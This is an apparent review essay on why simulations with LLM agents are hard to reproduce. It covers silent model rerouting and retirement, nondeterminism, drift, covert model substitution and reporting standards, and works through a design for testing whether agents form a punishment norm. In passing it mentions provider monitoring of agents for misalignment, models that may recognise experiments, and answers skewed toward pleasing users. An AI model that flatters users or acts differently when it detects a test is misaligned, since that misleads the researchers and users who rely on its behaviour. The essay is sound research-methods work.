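Naming a model version in an API request does not guarantee that the request will reach that version. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *The PIMMUR Principles* used Gemini 3.7 Flash as one of its six judges, so anyone who repeats that audit through Google's API now gets that judge's verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, without an error.

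Providers also change the software around a model. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models processed images but kept their names the same. It advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

An open model's name doesn't specify who runs it or at what numerical precision. Companies often *quantise* a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which can alter its answers. For their naming game, Ashery and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 2 on their own hardware and used the Llama 3 models through a service run by the company Hugging Face.

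A provider may also add its own instructions before the researcher's prompt, or filter the answers. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors some agent work for misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. In a simulated town, this could end the runs with the most cheating and conflict, which would bias the results just as discarding crashed runs does.

Researchers can no longer always set the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from the API version of 21 October 2026. Google has deprecated the setting, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom value, so researchers cannot run the naming game on that model at the original temperature of 0.5. GPT-6 Astra also does not return token probabilities. Researchers would have to use repeated answers to estimate the 1,365 choice probabilities that describe an agent in the two-word game.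 At 300 answers per probability, that takes about 410,000 calls.

OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a partial remedy for some of this uncertainty, a "system fingerprint" returned with each answer that identifies the server configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, the answers will mostly be identical. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the seed setting is deprecated in the older interface and missing from the newer one.

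None of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed recorded a build identifier such as this fingerprint, perhaps partly because some providers do not supply one. Without one, readers cannot check whether a study's first and last runs used the same configuration.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt ought to give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from September 2025, explains why it often does not:

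1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
2. To calculate the scores, the server adds up long lists of numbers. It divides this work differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, a group known as a *batch*.
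3. The size of the batch depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment.
4. A token's score can therefore differ slightly from one request to the next. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may win.
5. The model reads its own answer so far before it produces each new token, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

Repeating the same calculation on the same graphics processor gives identical results, so the essay rejects, in this case, the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The server would also give identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a researcher cannot control what other customers send. In models that pass each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts process it, as *DiFR*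 (2025) explains.

The lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a summary of the work, reports that the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. When the lab replaced the routines that depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Most simulations use a higher temperature, where answers vary anyway. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the rounding differences also shift token probabilities at these temperatures. These small shifts should hardly affect how often groups settle on M, but they can prevent a run from repeating exactly, even with the same seed.

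#### From one word to the whole group

Suppose two Llama 3.1 agents meet for the first time in the naming game and both pick M. In a second run, identical until then, a rounding difference makes the second agent pick Q. The first agent would almost certainly have repeated M after a match, but after the mismatch it almost certainly switches to Q. Its next partner then sees Q instead of M and stores it in memory, which may change that partner's next choice. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls the result "path-dependent irreproducibility".

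The changed letter may not affect the final outcome. Llama 3.1 groups always settled on M, so two runs with different histories would probably still end the same way. Claude groups did not all settle on the same letter, and an early chance event could decide which one a group chose. An exact repeat of one run is therefore a poor test of a claim about groups. A better test is whether a second set of runs produces a similar distribution of outcomes.

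### Evidence of drift

Researchers call a change in a model's behaviour over time *drift*. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also reports how much the answers in that study varied when the researchers asked the same version again. They differed at rates of only 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, so ordinary variation does not explain a fall of 33 points. Kaplan also describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour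 in long conversations had reversed.

Kaplan criticizes these studies because none states how small a change it could detect. His own test compares two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then measures models he has altered by known amounts. When the test finds no change, it also gives the largest change it could have missed.

Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. But when one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as that share increased.

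Because Kaplan induced the changes himself, the results don't measure how often providers cause drift, but they show that a drift test has to use the same settings as the study it supports. The original naming game, for example, limited each answer to six tokens, so a test that lets the model reason at length could miss a change that affects the game.

### Is this the model that the provider names?

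A model may differ between providers on the same day, as well as drift over time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines covert substitution, in which a provider saves money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. To avoid detection, the provider could mix answers from both models, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such differences. The test compares answers from an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider offers a model, with answers from a trusted copy. It checks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power to detect various alterations was 77.4 per cent.

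In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. Quantisation or an added watermark would also produce a difference, so a difference does not prove deceit.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these honest differences from substitution. It first adjusts for small shifts in the effective temperature, then counts the answers that the reference model would have been very unlikely to give. The audit met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. It also detected a provider that substituted another model in 10 per cent of answers. This took a few hundred requests and cost cents in API charges.

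Substituting 10 per cent of the answers could matter in the naming game, where one committed agent in 48 was enough to overturn Q among Llama 3 agents. But the substituted answers would be spread across all the agents, so they would probably have less influence than an agent that never changes its answer.

These audits rely on a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for closed models. Researchers can still compare an endpoint's current answers with ones they saved earlier. That would reveal a change since then, but not whether the provider was running the advertised model to begin with.

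### When the model is gone

Providers eventually withdraw their models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model, after which requests to it fail. The company acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and compliance. In practice, it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before their shutdown. Google Cloud's *model versions* states that requests for retired models typically return an error.

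For research, an error is better than Google's silent rerouting, which can put another model's answers into the data. The next table lists the status of several closed models on their developers' own APIs in early December 2026.

| Study | Closed model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (snapshot of 20 June 2024) | Retired on 28 October 2025 |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Shut down on 29 September 2025 |
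| *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Open only to past users since 18 September 2026 |
| Yang | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Requests go to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026 |
| Riedl | GPT-4.1 | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 |

Because of the restriction on Gemini 2.5, the original team may be able to rerun its experiment, but a critic who never used the model cannot. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model that Anthropic has retired may remain available there for a while.

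Anthropic retired the Claude model used in the naming game study about five months after the study appeared in *Science Advances*. The other three models have public weights. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, which left open whether they favoured M. More runs would settle this, but nobody can now do them through Anthropic's API.

### Two questions that a rerun can confuse

Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. If a new team runs the naming game with it and every group settles on Q, the team might conclude that the original result was wrong, but the two models may behave differently. If the groups favour M instead, the finding applies to a current model, but the original result could still have been a fluke or a programming error.

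A rerun on a newer model tests whether a claim holds for today's models. Checking whether the original result was real requires evidence about the original model, such as further runs of the same snapshot or a fresh analysis of the saved answers. The rerun may be all that matters to an operator choosing a model now, but a reader deciding how far to trust a published finding needs to know whether the original result was real.

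Researchers can compare results from the old and new models by running both side by side while the old one is still available. If it is already gone, they can check their code by rerunning an open model from the original study. A team that reproduces the Llama 3.1 result with its own code, but gets a different result with Claude Sonnet 5.5, has good reason to attribute the difference to the model rather than the code. The team still would not know why the new model differs, because models vary in their sensitivity to prompt formats, for instance, and newer ones may recognise more experiments.

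### Remedies and their costs

#### Open weights

Researchers who download a model's weights can keep them even if the developer changes or withdraws the model. They should publish a *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that others can confirm they have the same weights. If anything in the file changes, the checksum almost certainly will too. Researchers also need to record the software and hardware they used, because the checksum doesn't cover these and either can change the model's answers.

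Exact repetition is possible on fixed hardware but slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it cut throughput by about 61.5 per cent in Thinking Machines Lab's first version and about 34 per cent in a later version in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. It also describes *LLM-42* (2026), which saves time by enforcing identical answers only for requests that need them.

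Most claims about norms don't depend on reproducing a run exactly, because they concern rates over many runs. But exact reproduction would let a researcher run the same group twice, change a single message in the second run, and attribute every later difference to that message.

Open weights also let researchers measure the preferences behind agents' choices. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents choose among ten invented labels for 200 rounds. In every round they recorded each agent's chosen label and its probability of choosing each of the others. In nine runs with TinyLlama agents that remembered three interactions, the agents ended on a single label eight times, but their underlying preferences formed one connected cluster only twice, a difference that the chosen labels alone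 would not have shown.

The experiment also shows that results from one model may not hold for others in the same family. With random partners and some memory, every group reached full agreement at some point. All 18 groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents and all 18 groups of Qwen2.5-32B agents also fully agreed in the last round, but only 6 of the 18 groups of Qwen2.5-14B agents did. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although the 18 runs combine three temperatures and two memory lengths and reuse three seeds. The last-round criterion is strict, since a single dissenter counts as failure.

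The main drawback of open weights is that researchers cannot use them to answer questions about closed models. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and large open models need expensive hardware. Using a hosting company is easier, but researchers are then again unsure what precision the model runs at and whether another model has been substituted.

#### Archived outputs

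Saving every prompt and raw answer, with its date, settings and any build identifier, takes very little storage. If each exchange is five kilobytes, the 32,000 calls that Downes and colleagues made for their rebuilt naming game would fit in about 160 megabytes. Other researchers could then recode the behaviour, look for parser errors and repeat the statistics after the model has gone, but they could not find out how the agents would have responded to a different prompt.

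For a simple game, an archive can include a table of the model's 1,365 choice probabilities as well as past runs. Anyone can use the table to simulate new groups years after the model's retirement, but only for one prompt, one pair of words and one temperature. If somebody had saved such a table for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, researchers could still run tests on the question about its 26 to 14 split.

#### A reference test before and after

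Researchers can check whether a closed model changed during a study by sending it the same prompts before and after the study and comparing the answers. The prompts should come from the study itself. For the naming game, they should include prompts that give the agent a mixed memory, because the bias towards M did not appear when the memory was empty.

Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent in how often a model makes one choice, with 80 per cent power, takes about 390 answers before the study and as many after it. Testing seven memories would take about 2,700 calls before and 2,700 after, together about a sixth of the calls in the rebuilt naming game. Detecting a shift of five points would take about four times as many. Two samples collected on the same day would show how much the answers vary when the model has presumably not changed.

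If the results differ, the researchers know that something changed during the study but not when. They can alternate the experimental conditions from the start to reduce the risk of mistaking a change in the model for an effect of the experiment, which is greater if they finish one condition before beginning the next. A reference test in both May and October would have helped Ye and colleagues tell whether a change in GPT-5.2 explains the different effects of feed size in their two studies.

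#### Several model families

Repeating an experiment with models from several developers makes its findings depend less on any one model. Ashery and colleagues did this on a small scale, so their finding that groups reach consensus does not depend on the retired Claude model. Each added model raises the cost, and researchers have to report each model's results separately, because an average would hide differences like those among the three Qwen2.5 models.

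## Standards for testing and reporting a claim

A research team that uses fixed model versions and archives every answer may still fail to report how its program parsed those answers, or may choose its main outcome after seeing the data. Three proposals from 2026 address these problems. ODD+LLM is a template for describing a simulation, TRAILS lists design choices to vary, and a preregistration template helps researchers commit to a plan before they collect data.

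### Writing the simulation down

ODD is the usual standard for describing simulations whose agents follow hand-written rules. Its users specify the agents' behaviour as equations or rules. LLM agents have neither, so Downes and colleagues add five blocks to the standard.

| Block | What researchers record | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | Memory, possible actions, and how agents decide and communicate | 9 |
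| B. Identity | The persona's source, its exact text and any changes over time | 6 |
| C. Inference configuration | Model version, provider, settings and numerical precision | 2, plus 6 for each model role |
| D. Behavioural submodel | How the program builds a prompt and turns the answer into an action | 2, plus 15 for each kind of call |
| E. Validation | Number of runs, baselines, variation and sensitivity to wording | 10 |

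A model role is a job a model does in the study, such as playing an agent or judging transcripts. Block D is the core of the template. Its main entries for the baseline version of the rebuilt naming game are roughly as follows.

| Part of the call | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The last five interactions, the score over them and the two letters |
| Fixed text | An observer reasons step by step and predicts Player 1's next choice |
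| Memory format | A table of rounds, choices and payoffs, newest first |
| Options | Both letters, in a new random order for each call |
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens per answer |
| Parser | Take the letter after "CHOICE:", or else the last line that contains only one of the letters |
| Unreadable answer | Ask again up to three times with the same prompt, then pick a letter at random |
| What other agents see | An ordinary letter, even if the program picked it |
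| Failure rate | 127 of about 32,000 answers (0.4%) |

Downes and colleagues also print the parser's code, which shows that the program compares the whole word after the colon with the two letters. It would therefore reject "CHOICE: M." because of the full stop. If a model always ended its answer this way, it would fail every retry, and the program would replace all its choices with random letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely caused trouble, but anyone reusing the parser with another model could mistake a punctuation habit for a failure to form conventions.

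### Varying the design

TRAILS, by Ye and colleagues, covers two kinds of change. Eight dimensions concern the design: the model, the agents' descriptions, their internal states, their memory, the interaction rules, any interventions, the environment and the population. Five more concern how the program presents an unchanged design to the model, such as the format of a persona or the order of the instructions.

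No study can vary everything. Ye and colleagues advise researchers to choose changes that bear on the claimed mechanism, to try several values of each, and to test several model families before they generalise. An audit card then takes them through five steps. They state the claim, list the changes and say which of them ought to matter, fix the number of runs and the criteria before looking at results, report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and give one of four verdicts:

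- **Robust:** the claim survives the changes tested.
- **Scope-limited:** the claim holds only under certain conditions that belong to the phenomenon, as when an echo chamber forms only in some networks.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** the claim depends on something that should not matter, such as bullet points.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence does not settle whether the claim survives.

Researchers who decide which changes should matter only after seeing the results can turn the third verdict into the second by declaring the troublesome wording part of their theory. Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own experiments only after running them, and they say that these were not preregistered audits. A team also has to say beforehand how much a result can change and still be called robust.

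### Committing in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows why it may be needed with a study of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The study ran 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is usual in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have reported whichever conclusion they liked.

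The example exaggerates the freedom researchers usually have, because each version used only one question. A normal study would average over several questions, which would narrow the range. But the other choices alone still allow 486 versions.

Vaccaro's template covers the exact model versions, complete prompts, settings, main outcome, statistical test and treatment of unreadable answers. Researchers also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. They may adapt the design during the study if they write down the rule beforehand, such as lengthening the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20 per cent. They can also register many versions of the design, provided they report all of them.

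A dishonest team could still run a hundred pilots, register the one that worked and not report the rest. Vaccaro accepts this, but argues that a dated public record makes deception riskier.

Somebody who starts a simulated town to see what happens has no hypothesis to register. Vaccaro proposes labeling the result as exploratory and testing it in a separate preregistered study. This is much easier with simulations than in most social science. If a religion appears in one town, the researchers can write down what counts as a religion, then start new towns with different random seeds.

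### What the standards leave out

A study could follow all three proposals and still count norms with a judge that is usually wrong. ODD+LLM records a judge's model version and settings but has no item for its accuracy. It requires a full description of only the main call, so the judge's prompt may also be missing. TRAILS treats measurement as a later step outside the simulation, although Ye and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that claims about mechanisms need checks on measurement. Vaccaro's template fixes the judge's prompt and version in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a judge for the results it gives but does not show that the judge is accurate. All three need an entry for the judge's sensitivity and specificity against blind human coding, measured separately in each condition.

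According to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), the older Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist only partly covers an agent run, because it was designed for training and deals with matters such as seeds and hardware.

None of the three proposals describes a test of whether the model recognises the experiment or whether the prompt contains a request for the result. ODD+LLM does give readers the exact prompt, so they may notice either problem.

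### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to claim that "agents develop a norm of punishing free riders". The closest study is *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a common pot that the program multiplies and shares equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by contributing nothing. In each round, agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another player one token or to take away three.

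People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models' ratios ranged from 0.00 to 0.88, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models strongly prefer rewards. But in the runs of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, no agent ever contributed five tokens or fewer out of 20, the study's definition of a free rider. The agents may have punished so little because there was hardly anyone to punish. The program also gave all agents new identifiers each round, so they couldn't hold a particular agent accountable for failing to punish a free rider. The study ran most models five times and two models once.

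#### The behaviour and the sanction

A better design guarantees an offence by including a scripted player that always contributes nothing. This player and five LLM agents play 20 rounds under fixed names. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) takes this rate from an experiment with people. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but earns the group 2.4. After seeing the contributions, and who punished whom in the previous round, each agent may pay one token to take three from another player.

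Agents show the behaviour only when they pay to punish a player who contributed five tokens or fewer, not when they merely talk about punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in 30 runs deliberated about rules for their society, and many proposals contained words such as "penalty", but these all referred to deductions by the system or an overseer. No group proposed that agents should pay to punish one another, so a keyword search would have falsely detected a norm of doing so.

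Punishing costs tokens, so each agent gains by leaving it to the others. Punishing is a norm, rather than a habit the agents happen to share, only if they also sanction those who fail to punish. In this game, that means punishing an agent that contributed well but left the free rider alone in the previous round. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) traces the name for such second-order rules, *metanorms*, to Robert Axelrod. A team that only wants to show that punishment keeps contributions up should claim "a norm of contributing, enforced by punishment", and compare contributions with and without punishment.

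#### Conditions and sample size

| Condition | What changes | What it means if punishing is just as common as in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Full game | Nothing | (reference condition) |
| Protected | Agents can punish the scripted player but not one another | The threat of sanctions does not sustain the punishing |
| Replayed | Each agent plays with choices recorded in an unrelated pilot run, and receives the punishments recorded there | Agents do not need to respond to one another |
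| Alone | As in the replayed condition, but the agent neither sees nor receives any punishment | Each agent would have punished anyway |

The run is the unit of analysis. In the last five rounds, the five agents have 25 opportunities to punish the scripted player, and the run's score is the share of these they take. With 85 runs per condition, the team has 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 21 percentage points, even in the worst case, where every group punishes either always or never. The claim requires the full game to score higher than all three baselines. The team need not correct for making three comparisons within a model, because the claim fails if any one of them fails.

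#### Models and wording

The three models should come from different developers, and at least one should have open weights with a published checksum. For closed models, the team uses dated snapshots, alternates between conditions, and sends the same reference prompts before and after the study.

Each condition's 85 runs divide into 17 for each of five versions of the prompt. One version could be a paragraph, one a list and one a table. Another could say "reduce a player's tokens" instead of "punish", and the last could turn the game into a story about neighbours who maintain a well. Seventeen runs are enough to detect a wording that reverses the result, but not one that changes it modestly.

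Researchers must not indicate who deserves punishment in any version of the instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept this out of their main instructions, but the story version they used as a robustness check includes assigning punishment tokens to "those who don't invest sufficiently", and so contains the norm the experiment was designed to detect.

#### Human coding

The main outcome can be measured without a judge, because the log records each punishment as a number. This is a good reason to prefer games to open-ended towns when a game can test the claim. Unreadable answers go in a separate category and do not count as decisions not to punish.

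If the team also wants to claim that agents cite a rule, someone has to code the agents' written reasons. Drawing one punishment decision at random from each run gives 1,020 texts. At half a minute per text, two people working independently, without knowing which condition each text came from, would need about eight and a half hours each. An automated judge could then code the remaining texts, and the team could estimate its errors from this sample.

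#### Results that would refute the claim

The team states in advance the smallest difference that would support the claim, say 20 points. If the full game and a baseline score the same, the margin of error is at most 15 points, which rules out a true difference of 20 and refutes the claim for that model. If they differ by 10 points, the result could be inconclusive, because the true difference might be zero or more than 20.

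The claim also fails if agents punish high contributors as often as free riders. If the claim holds with the paragraph but not with the list, the verdict is "implementation-sensitive".

Whether the pattern counts as a norm depends on the definition used. If every run of the full game ended with the same level of punishing, the pattern would fail the test of multiple equilibria that Anagnou and Salge propose. The team should therefore say beforehand whether its claim requires different outcomes in different runs. Anagnou and Salge make an exception for norms that outlast their sanctions, but it does not apply to the protected condition, because agents there never faced sanctions from one another. Testing that exception would require another condition that removes the sanctions halfway through.

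#### The bill

Five agents making two decisions in each of 20 rounds need 200 calls per run. With 85 runs for each combination of four conditions and three models, the total is 1,020 runs and 204,000 calls, before any retries.

The price of a run depends mostly on the model. In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose runs needed up to 315 calls, paid $0.19 per run for GPT-4o-mini, $7.16 for GPT-4o and $55.49 for o1-preview. At those rates, 1,020 runs would cost about $190 with GPT-4o-mini, which a student could afford, about $7,300 with GPT-4o, and about $57,000 with o1-preview, which would require a grant.

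### Matching the evidence to the claim

Not every claim needs all of this. Ye and colleagues distinguish exploratory claims, claims about mechanisms and claims that guide policy, and ask for stronger audits at each step. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also argues for explicit limits on the claims such simulations can support. The steps for the punishment claim could look like this.

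| Claim | Evidence it needs | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents punished free riders in some runs" | Complete logs and the number of runs attempted | 4,000 for 20 runs of one model |
| "Sanctions among agents sustain the punishing" | All four conditions with one model | 68,000 |
| "LLM agents develop this norm" | The same with several model families | 204,000 for three |
| "Operators can rely on this norm" | Tests of the agents, prompts and tools that the operator will use | Depends on the system |

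Results from three models are weak evidence about LLM agents in general, given how differently the format of a persona affected GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A claim that names the models is safer. If the policy concerns people, the team also needs evidence from people, however well the simulation does in its audit.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate AI developers, regulators, funders and customers to study how benchmarks affect the market, and they present the results only as hypotheses for others to test. The statistics come from large batches of runs in which the actors follow simple rules. Language models play the actors in a smaller number of runs, which Dave and colleagues use mainly to read the actors' reasoning and check the direction of the results. This saves a great deal of money, but the statistics then describe the rule-driven actors,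 and researchers could easily miss a surprising habit of the language models.

### Objections

Some researchers object that every method is sensitive to design. Surveys depend on the wording of questions, and ordinary simulations depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues agree, and reply that this is why other fields developed sensitivity checks. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much sensitivity is acceptable, which the audit card leaves to the researchers. An effect that shrinks by a third when somebody rewrites the prompt may still be worth reporting.

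Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anybody can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions and report only one. Medical researchers register their systematic reviews even though re-analysing published studies is also nearly free. Publishing the code does not solve the problem, because it lets others repeat the final version but does not show them the earlier ones.

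The opposite complaint is that small groups can't afford full audits. Ye and colleagues answer that a modest claim needs only a modest audit, and that a team can list what it did not test so that others can take it up. A small group could run the audit in the first row of the table above for a few dollars with a cheap model. This answer is less helpful to a small group that wants to make a strong claim about a mechanism, which may have to share the work or settle for a weaker claim.

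Documenting a study takes time as well as money. Downes and colleagues documented their own with one configuration file and a results section, but they have not measured how much effort this would take other researchers. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) found that language models, under human supervision, can help to fill in a related standard on how simulations use data, and suggests that the approach could extend to ODD. The model would need the code as well as the paper, because the paper may leave out details such as a retry rule.

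Strict rules might stifle exploration, which matters because many findings about language models began as surprises. Vaccaro leaves exploratory work largely free as long as researchers label it, and so do Ye and colleagues. The greater danger is in how reviewers would apply the rules. If journals came to treat exploratory work as weak, researchers would have a reason to present their surprises as predictions, which preregistration is meant to prevent.

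In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for using simulations freely. They argue that language models can already stand in for human subjects in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They name five obstacles to wider use, all of which they consider tractable: answers that vary too little, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, answers skewed toward pleasing the user, human-like results produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings.

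The strongest evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite is a study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Anthis and colleagues say that it predicted 91 per cent of the variation in effects. This figure is apparently a correlation of 0.91, since an older model scored −9 per cent on the same scale and a share of variation can't be negative. A correlation of 0.91 would mean that GPT-4 predicted about 83 per cent of the variation. That is still impressive, although laypeople scored 84 on the scale where GPT-4 scored 91.

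This evidence concerns predictions of how people respond individually to a survey, so it has little bearing on whether groups of agents form norms, where errors can build up as agents react to one another. The optimistic case is also compatible with stricter standards. Anthis and colleagues themselves encourage researchers to preregister their simulations' predictions before anyone collects the human data, and say that they had not yet seen this done.

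### Whether reporting standards improve replication

Nobody has shown that testing and reporting standards make simulations with LLM agents easier to reproduce or claims about them more likely to hold up. Downes and colleagues state that they have not tested whether ODD+LLM helps anyone rebuild a simulation. Ye and colleagues showed that results can be fragile, which is a reason to audit them, but they did not show that audited claims hold up better later.

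Psychology offers indirect evidence. In a large 2015 replication project, 97 per cent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies since then tend to find smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers were selecting less, but the evidence is mixed. One of the three comparisons cited, by van den Akker and colleagues, found larger samples in preregistered studies but neither smaller effects nor fewer positive results. Researchers who choose to preregister may also differ from those who do not, and finding a smaller effect does not show that it will replicate.

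A direct test would require fairly few resources for LLM agents. Downes and colleagues plan to have readers reconstruct model calls from completed templates. A stronger test would randomly give programmers either the paper alone or the paper with its template, have each programmer rebuild the simulation, and compare how often the two groups recover the original result.
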